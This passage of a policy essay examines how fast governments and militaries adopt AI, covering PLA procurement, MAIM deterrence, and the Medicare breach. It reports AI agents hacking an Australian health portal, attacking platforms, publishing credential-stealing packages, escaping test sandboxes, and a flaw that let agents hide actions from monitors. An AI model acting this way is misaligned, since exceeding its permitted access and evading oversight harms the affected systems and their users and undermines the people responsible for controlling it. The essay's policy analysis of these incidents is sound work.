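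The best public evidence comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA asked companies for tools to find ships and submarines, to forecast social unrest from news and social media, and to produce and detect deepfakes. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles, and some were for language models, including DeepSeek's.

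Many of the requests have small budgets and require the supplier to finish within three to six months of signing the contract. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is experimenting widely and doesn't expect every project to succeed. The deadline covers only building a product, often a prototype, so it leaves out most of the integration delay. The collection contains no classified documents or requests for major weapons, and it doesn't show whether the products worked or whether any unit adopted them. CSET has separately collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded to 1,560 organisations in the same two years. These show that the PLA is buying as well as requesting, but not whether it uses what it buys.

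There is reason to think that China's integration delay is long too. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article by the same three researchers, says that Chinese leaders don't trust the PLA's chain of command and want AI to make up for weak and inexperienced officers. Officers with poor judgement may also be bad at noticing when the software is wrong. The PLA has little combat experience and lacks much of the data needed to train military AI, such as the electromagnetic signatures of foreign radars. It still has to train drone operators and stop them from destroying one another's drones. Bresnick adds in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that centralised decision-making may prevent the PLA from making good use of software that advises commanders.

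Chinese experts also see obstacles to developing and deploying military AI, which CSET found them discussing in 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022. Many of the more recent requests also exclude companies that have operated for less than three years, a barrier familiar from Western procurement.

The Foreign Affairs article predicts that rapid prototyping will speed up the PLA's learning and keep the gap with the United States narrow. That is plausible, because an army that tries many cheap systems finds out sooner which ones fail. But many American pilot projects never spread beyond the unit that tried them, and the evidence from China ends too early to show whether the same will happen there.

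### Capabilities that need little absorption

A long integration delay protects the follower only if the leader's armed forces have to integrate the technology. In 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of the research organisation RAND set out five hard national security problems that AGI poses: a country might suddenly acquire decisive "wonder weapons"; the balance of power might shift more broadly; AI might help people without expertise make weapons of mass destruction; AI systems might become a threat as agents in their own right; and the pursuit of AGI might itself create instability. The last three could happen before any army had changed its procedures. A broad shift in power is the kind of change Ding's theory describes and would probably be slow, so the dispute is mainly about wonder weapons.

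Cyber operations are the most likely exception. A few dozen specialists in an intelligence agency can use a model to search foreign networks for flaws without retraining an army, as the NSA has done with Mythos. Suppose such teams in both countries need only one month to put a new model to work. At the old pace, the leader has a capability in month 1 and the follower in month 7. With the tenfold acceleration, the leader's team has a capability with m = 12 in month 2, and the follower's team gets it in month 19. The leader then has almost 17 months to use it before the follower can.

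The design of new weapons is a second candidate. Help Net Security's *Los Alamos researchers warn AI may upend national security* reports that researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, are worried about strategic surprise. Defence planning has always had to keep the development of defences in step with scientific progress, and the researchers think AI has made science move too fast for defences to keep up. A team might need a year and millions of dollars to develop a new cryptographic method, whereas AI agents could try tens of thousands of variations for a few hundred dollars. A country could search cheaply for threats that nobody has imagined, and a defence system built to last 30 or 50 years might become irrelevant in a fraction of that time.

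Cryptography suits this argument unusually well because agents can do much of the testing on a computer. Help Net Security also mentions the researchers' example of AI helping to discover nearly 400,000 stable compounds, which would previously have taken more than a century. Someone still has to make each compound, find a military use for it and build a factory to produce it. Faster search removes the delay in finding compounds but may lengthen these later steps, since engineers would have far more candidates than they could test.

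In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect superintelligence to speed up all later military innovation. They distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would also be safe from nuclear retaliation, perhaps because it could locate every submarine and mobile launcher or shoot down every missile.

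The political scientist James Fearon thinks a strategic monopoly is very unlikely. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he points out that nobody can test a disarming first strike under real conditions, and that the defender has many ways to spoil one, such as using decoys, moving its launchers at random and keeping critical computers off networks. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States could keep its missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russia could keep its own in Lake Baikal. Missile defence is even harder, since an attacker could smuggle in a bomb instead. Even a country with an enormous lead in AI couldn't safely invade a nuclear power, so Fearon sees less reason for extreme measures to stop China from reaching AGI first.

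Fearon is less confident about wars that don't threaten a nuclear power's survival. China might use AI-enhanced targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A country that could remove every intruder from its own military networks while shutting down the enemy's command systems might briefly have a great advantage, though he doesn't know whether this is realistic. To exploit it, the country would need ships, missiles and trained troops in place when the enemy's systems failed, so a lead in cyber capability is worth most to a state that has already built the conventional forces it needs.

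Defenders also have to adopt new technology. Fearon's countermeasures require the defender to redesign communications, build decoys and move launchers, and he notes that in a conventional war it would benefit from time to adjust. If the defender needs 11 years, the average for major American weapon programmes, a 17-month lead could leave it exposed for much longer than 17 months. Slow adoption therefore makes it harder for the leader to attack with new equipment, but also for its rival to defend itself.

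### Acting against an expected lead

A rival may act before it is clear which of these arguments is right. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They expect states to sabotage any rival that bids for dominance through AI, using methods that range from covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs to missile strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and believe it already exists between the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they propose that states tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them.

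Slow adoption by the leader can weaken the follower's motive for sabotage. In the example without acceleration, the follower fields every capability first and has little reason to attack. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first because it expects to be better at using the technology. It would then prioritize espionage, and attacking the laboratories it was copying would be counterproductive. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control and use an AGI built by a private company.

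With the tenfold acceleration, slow military adoption can strengthen the follower's motive to attack early. Its leaders would know that their forces will be ahead until month 38 and far behind by month 42. If they thought a war was likely anyway, they would prefer to fight it before their forces fell behind. Sabotage would have to come much sooner, because the leader's companies finish the model that lets its forces catch up three years before those forces field it, in month 2. If the follower attacked only after seeing new capabilities in the field, it would be too late to prevent the research behind them.

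The rival would have to guess all these dates. Mueller argues that stability depends less on how close a country is to AGI than on what other leaders believe about it. Military strength is also becoming harder to judge. Scharre told Rodriguez that countries can count each other's aircraft and tanks but may have no way to compare the software controlling two drone swarms except to fight. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Mueller, thinks the greatest danger is a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, and that faster development could shorten it. But if the leader's companies reached AGI quickly and its armed forces then spent three years integrating it in secret, those three years of ambiguity would come after AGI arrived.

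The main objection to MAIM is that sabotage might start the war it is supposed to prevent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as promising but warns that it risks military escalation. If companies protected their projects well against hackers and other saboteurs, a rival could threaten them only with a missile strike, and that situation would be dangerously unstable. The paper also argues that deterrence might slow AI progress but could not plausibly halt it permanently. Mueller notes that a country can't give its AI industry the best possible protection while also leaving it vulnerable enough to reassure a rival. Covert attacks are also hard to deter, because the attacker may expect to escape blame.

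Deterrence also requires some agreement about what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that defining such thresholds and monitoring rival projects are problems with no purely technical solution. A threshold is especially hard to define for research automation because the automation arrives gradually. A company whose AI writes most of its code hasn't necessarily made its research ten times as fast, and it may not know when it is close to doing so. A rival that waited for clear evidence might find that the decisive models already existed, while one that acted on early signs might bomb a project whose results the other side's armed forces would have needed years to use.

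## What could go wrong if a government falls behind or hurries to catch up?

A rival state has to guess what an American AI company can do, but the U.S. government may not know much more. Officials who can't judge a company's systems may learn of a danger only when the company decides to tell them. If they then rush to adopt those systems, they may expose their own agencies to the same danger.

### The Medicare breach

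In June 2026, OpenAI asked an AI agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password, then read internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

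In November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline, so readers can work out how long each delay lasted.

| Period in 2026 | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI |
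| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | OpenAI and, from 11 September, the agency that runs Medicare, but not the Prime Minister's office |

These are Australian dates. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives 84 days between the breach and OpenAI's notice because it counts from 18 June, presumably the American date.

Better AI in government could have shortened some of these periods more than others. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wants investigators to find out why the government's own systems missed the breach. An AI monitor might have caught the agent, or an AI tester might have found the flaw first. For 29 days, only OpenAI knew about the breach, and the company says it spent that time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says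 OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Better government software couldn't have shortened that period, but a legal deadline for reporting would have helped.

The last nine days were mostly the government's fault. OpenAI emailed a mailbox that the agency, Services Australia, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check, and took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. Either a model or a duty officer assigned to watch the mailbox could have read the email in seconds.

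Existing laws might not have required OpenAI to report the breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the European Union requires makers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents". Legislators wrote the definition for finished products, so it covers deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in that damages nothing physical may not count. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they aren't binding. The law may also not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

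OpenAI did tell European regulators about its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It didn't report a May incident in which its agents flooded a public registry of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It hasn't said whether it reported the Australian breach. In California, three of the four kinds of incident that companies must report involve physical harm that has already happened. LawAI recommends that companies report observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, whether or not anyone is hurt.

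Reports help only if officials can judge them. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a pilot review, METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research found several flaws in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this. A government without its own testers would have to trust the company's account of what the agents did and whether the repairs work.

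Power can also shift inside a government. Vaintrob reported in 2025 that the Department of Defense accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts, but historically only a minority of federal IT spending. Departments that use AI well can handle more work, so they may gradually take over responsibilities from other departments without Congress deciding that they should.

### Why attackers can move first

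In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why AI could help attackers quickly even though they expect it to change the economy slowly. Their economic forecast depends on how fast organisations change, while the harm from misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. An attacker doesn't need any organisation to change. A hospital that adopts a model has to protect its patients and persuade its doctors, but a criminal using the same model against the hospital can accept failing nine times in ten.

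By the same reasoning, some attacks will remain difficult. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, specialised equipment and skills that are hard to learn from text. Governments can act now to make these harder to get, for example by screening orders for synthetic biology products more carefully.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting access to dangerous capabilities. Openly available models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions would delay access by only months and would have to become harsher as models improved. They would rather invest in resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders still benefited, because they used the same tools and had better access to their own systems. Defenders fared worse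 in the early days of the internet, when for a brief period 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

The software precedent is weakest for the organisations Narayanan and Kapoor worry about most: schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. Many of them can't use a defensive tool well even if it is free. A repair also doesn't help until it reaches the people who need it. In October OpenAI disclosed a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Developers had corrected it in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they didn't release a new version at the time, so most users went without the repair for about eight months. An attacker with a good enough model might have found the flaw by comparing the corrected code with the released version.

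Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of "months" also assumes that other developers keep up. In the earlier example where only the leader's research became ten times as fast, the follower's companies reached one capability almost 17 months after the leader's. If the leading company withheld a model with that capability from the public, defenders would have well over a year to prepare. Restrictions would then be more useful than Narayanan and Kapoor think, at least until someone stole the model.

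### Could a private group outgun an army?

Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report on software intelligence explosions, describes a more extreme danger in *Accelerating tech progress + slow military procurement → cheap decisive strategic advantage*. If technology advances 30 times as fast as it has in recent history and the armed forces take three years to procure it, their equipment will be 90 years out of date at the old pace, which Davidson rounds to 100. The United States spends about $1 trillion a year on its military. He suggests that someone with technology 30 to 100 years ahead could defeat that military for a hundredth as much, or $10 billion. A company might try this, or a clique inside the government that bypassed normal procurement. No legitimate buyer would acquire such weapons first, because only the military may buy them and it buys slowly.

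The 90-year figure assumes that all the relevant technology advances 30 times as fast throughout the three-year delay. Suppose half the work on a new weapon is design, which AI speeds up 30-fold, and the other half is building and testing at the old pace. The whole process would be less than twice as fast, and a three-year delay would leave the military about six years behind. Even if AI sped up 90% of the work, the delay would leave it about 23 years behind. And if the 30-fold pace lasted only six months, it would produce 15 years of progress, so the gap would stop growing long before it reached 90 years.

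The private group has delays too. If it needs a year to build its weapons and learn to use them, its technology will be 60 years ahead of the army's when it fields them, or 30 years ahead if it needs two. Even 30 years is an enormous lead, but much of the delay would come from building factories. An engineer in 1926 with perfect blueprints for a modern computer chip couldn't have made one, because neither the machines that make chips nor the machines that make those machines existed. Robots might build such a chain of factories quickly, but then the argument requires an industrial revolution as well as a research one, and the private group would have to carry out its part of the industrial one without anyone stopping it.

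Davidson doesn't derive the hundredfold saving from any past war. Ruzic puts the price of a Reaper drone at $30 million, so $10 billion would buy about 330 of them, with nothing left for missiles or crews. An army from the 1920s couldn't have shot many of them down, but 330 drones can't occupy a country. Better factories might make weapons far cheaper, but much of the trillion dollars pays for people and bases that new technology doesn't immediately make worthless.

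Secrecy may be the hardest requirement for a private group building weapons. A large AI company could probably find $10 billion, since OpenAI's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025. But suppliers would notice strange orders and neighbours would notice test flights, and the government could send the police or cut off the electricity before the weapons were ready. If AI did most of the work, the group would need fewer human accomplices, which would reduce the risk of a leak, but it would still have a factory to hide.

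The argument works much better for weapons that need no new factories. A group with a secret model far ahead of everyone else's could break into military networks or put better software into drones that anyone can buy. The group might then seize a government without defeating its army. That scenario is closer to the fear in *AI 2027* about a few people controlling the most capable AI.

### The dangers of catching up

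Vaintrob thinks it would also be a mistake for a government to respond to all this by adopting AI as fast as it can. Her "dual imperative" is that governments can't put off adopting AI, but adopting it hastily could backfire. She argues that delaying now makes a rushed adoption later more likely.

Suppose the intelligence unit replaces its model every year and capability doubles every four months. Each new model is eight times as capable as the last, and the analysts have a year to learn its faults. If the unit instead keeps its old model for three years and then misses an attack, a minister may order it to install the newest one within weeks. That model is 512 times as capable as the one the analysts know. By then there may also be fewer suppliers, which would reduce the government's bargaining power, and the rush would leave less time to compare them.

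A hurried agency is likely to cut testing first. Vaintrob is especially worried about automated military systems that escalate a conflict, and about systems that interact in ways nobody tested. The Pentagon's 30-day rule already leaves little time for tests, and October's audit found that the Pentagon's responsible-AI office had been understaffed.

Officials may also trust a system that serves someone else. Whoever controls a government's models could influence what they recommend in ways that are hard to detect. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* adds that a perfectly obedient system can be dangerous too. Soldiers and civil servants sometimes refuse illegal orders because of conscience or the risk of prison, but a model might not. If a president used one to search every available record for crimes, it would probably find thousands, and he could prosecute his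 opponents while ignoring his friends. The victims would have trouble proving in court that he had singled them out.

A company that an agency can't replace can charge more and resist oversight, but the agency may also try to coerce the company. In its analysis of the Anthropic ruling, LawAI warns that the court's broad reading of "manipulate" could cover ordinary business decisions, such as ending security updates for an old operating system. Officials could then control a supplier they dislike by threatening it with a supply-chain designation.

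Vaintrob warns that other countries may see rapid adoption as a threat and speed up their own, and that government orders may draw more investment into AI. These dangers matter most for military uses, so she suggests paying more attention to uses that also benefit other countries.

She also asks what outsiders should prepare for if the American government doesn't adopt AI at a steady pace. In one scenario, it never catches up and becomes largely ineffective. She would then rely more on independent auditors, on institutions in countries such as Britain or the Netherlands, and on direct work with AI companies. In the other, it ignores AI for years and then adopts it in a panic after a crisis. For that scenario, she wants experts on standby, and tools and training that agencies can use at short notice.

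Critics of her paper doubted that competence was the main problem. They argued that using AI companies' products won't make an unwilling government regulate them, and that officials who depend on a model may become more reluctant to restrict the company that makes it. Government purchases would also add to the companies' revenue and might speed up AI progress. Vaintrob replied that private customers matter far more for revenue, and that a government without its own expertise would be even easier for companies to influence. She thinks good regulation needs both competence and willingness. The Medicare case supports her, because Australia had no rule that ensured it a prompt warning, and when the warning came, nobody read it until the next day.

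The critics also noted that Vaintrob offers little evidence that gradual adoption is safer. The US Navy's experience provides some, since it lost two carriers while it was still learning to use them together. But the Navy hadn't learned much from years of peacetime exercises. Vaintrob's argument therefore holds only if an agency spends the extra time testing and changing its procedures. An agency that spends three years using a model for emails will be hardly better prepared than one that waited.

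### Which speed does each remedy change?

Some remedies shorten L, the age of the model an agency is using, while others lengthen D, the time AI capability takes to double. Building resilience changes neither, and requiring congressional approval deliberately lengthens L.

| Remedy | Intended effect | What it doesn't change |
|---|---|---|
| Faster and safer adoption | Shortens L for ordinary work | The speed of research |
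| Automated procurement | Shortens the access delay | The time people need to learn |
| Emergency expert teams | Shorten L in a crisis | L in normal times |
| Resilience | Makes a gap less harmful | The gap itself |
| Congressional approval | Lengthens L for a few dangerous uses | L for everything else |
| A slower frontier | Lengthens D | The government's own delays |

Vaintrob prefers measures that serve both speed and safety. She would let one agency's approval count in another, separate low-risk uses clearly from high-risk ones, pay technical staff more and give the government its own testers. She would start with the agencies that matter most for advanced AI, such as NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the export-control office. This is sensible, since it is much easier to bring a few thousand people up to date than three million. *Radical Optionality* makes a related case for building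 institutional capacity early, because transformative AI may arrive within ten years and nobody knows what it will be able to do. But these reforms take years, and faster research could cancel out their effect in the meantime.

Davidson would go further and automate the procurement process itself, because people may be too slow during an intelligence explosion. But he also fears that a small group might acquire overwhelming weapons, and controlling an automated procurement system would greatly help such a group. Slow procurement wastes time, but it requires many people to agree before the government buys weapons. Davidson wants procurement to be both safe and fast but doesn't explain how to achieve this. Safety would require at least that a separate system, under different control, check every purchase.

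One advantage of emergency teams is that a government can prepare them now. Vaintrob points out that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act already allows agencies to borrow outside experts. But many of the best candidates work for the companies whose products the agency would be buying. They would also arrive without knowing how the agency works, and learning that is the slowest part of integration. A team that had rehearsed with the intelligence unit could do much better than one that first met it during a crisis, but rehearsals take up the unit's time in ordinary years.

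Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge the main weakness of resilience, which is that it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. They think decades of accumulated vetoes and procedures have made it hard for the American state to act. A president can restrict a few AI companies with one order, but he can't order every hospital to install its updates. Resilience therefore depends on the same slow institutions that created the gap. It can still help where it doesn't rely on the newest AI. For example, a hospital with working backups can recover from an attack without knowing which model the attacker used.

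LawAI proposes that Congress ban certain uses of AI by default, such as criminal investigations, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. Agencies could develop and test systems for these purposes, but the president would have to submit each proposed deployment to Congress, with test results, safeguards and a list of permitted users. Congress would then vote on an ordinary law to allow the deployment. A new congressional office with staff for both parties would examine the proposals.

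LawAI admits that giving a gridlocked Congress more to decide could cripple the government's capacity. It answers that automating the executive without stronger oversight would be disastrous, which may be true but doesn't end the gridlock. If a vote takes a year and capability doubles every four months, Congress would approve a model when one eight times as capable was available. LawAI would let Congress permit some updates in advance, but replacing the model could change the behaviour that Congress had examined. A year's delay may be acceptable for secret police work but might not be for defending a network against a new kind of attack, so much would depend on how narrowly Congress drew the list.

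### Slowing the frontier

Lengthening D from four months to six would reduce the 18-month-old model's disadvantage from a factor of 23 to a factor of eight. Cutting L to 12 months would have the same effect. Lengthening D would slow research, which would help every government, including those that never reform, and the frontier could still move at two-thirds of its present speed.

The pauses of 2026 were much smaller than this. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. According to Axios, that pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents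 found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

If progress had stopped completely for those 11 days, the frontier would have been about 6% lower, assuming a doubling time of four months. OpenAI paused to repair its defences and says it did so. The pause gave governments hardly any time to catch up, but it does show that a leading company can stop training at short notice, which any agreement to slow down would require.

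Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed more lasting measures in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and countries to cooperate. The news agency ANI reported that month that Anthropic had committed to the first step and that OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised to match it. Evaluators would improve oversight without lengthening D. The other two steps could lengthen it, but a company can't take them alone.

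The main objection to a slowdown is that a rival might not slow down too. President Trump argues that a slowdown could give Chinese companies an advantage and that law enforcement can deal with people who misuse AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). His worry about China applies more to cyber operations, where a small team can use a lead almost immediately, than to capabilities that armed forces take years to field. A slowdown that both countries could verify would address the objection, but checking the speed of research inside a company is harder than counting missiles.

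Law enforcement is also a poor substitute for slower progress, since it usually acts after the harm is done. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a task force that the Department of Justice announced on 5 November to coordinate its work on AI and write guidance for prosecutors. Prosecutors know how to handle a criminal who uses a model to break into a bank, but if an agent breaks in on its own during a test, LawAI notes that courts would first have to resolve difficult questions about intent and the company's responsibility.

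Trump and the heads of leading AI companies instead signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, independent auditors and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The accord leaves open turning these promises into law later, but none of them limits the speed of research.

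On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Its leaders include the Pentagon's Emil Michael and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. They have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. They will also review how companies report breaches and recommend ways the government can strengthen its response using its existing powers. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds that the force will consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, religious organisations and the public.

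The force could help with the oversight problem, and a director of national intelligence is well placed to notice when his own analysts are using old models. But Clayton has no background in the technology industry, and he has described his main task as making sure that America comes first. A review limited to existing authorities also can't create the legal deadline that was missing in the Medicare case, though the force could ask Congress for one in its report.

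Members of the force met the companies on 3 December to set deadlines for the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each will also aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then. None of the milestones announced that day requires a company to tell the government what its auditor finds.
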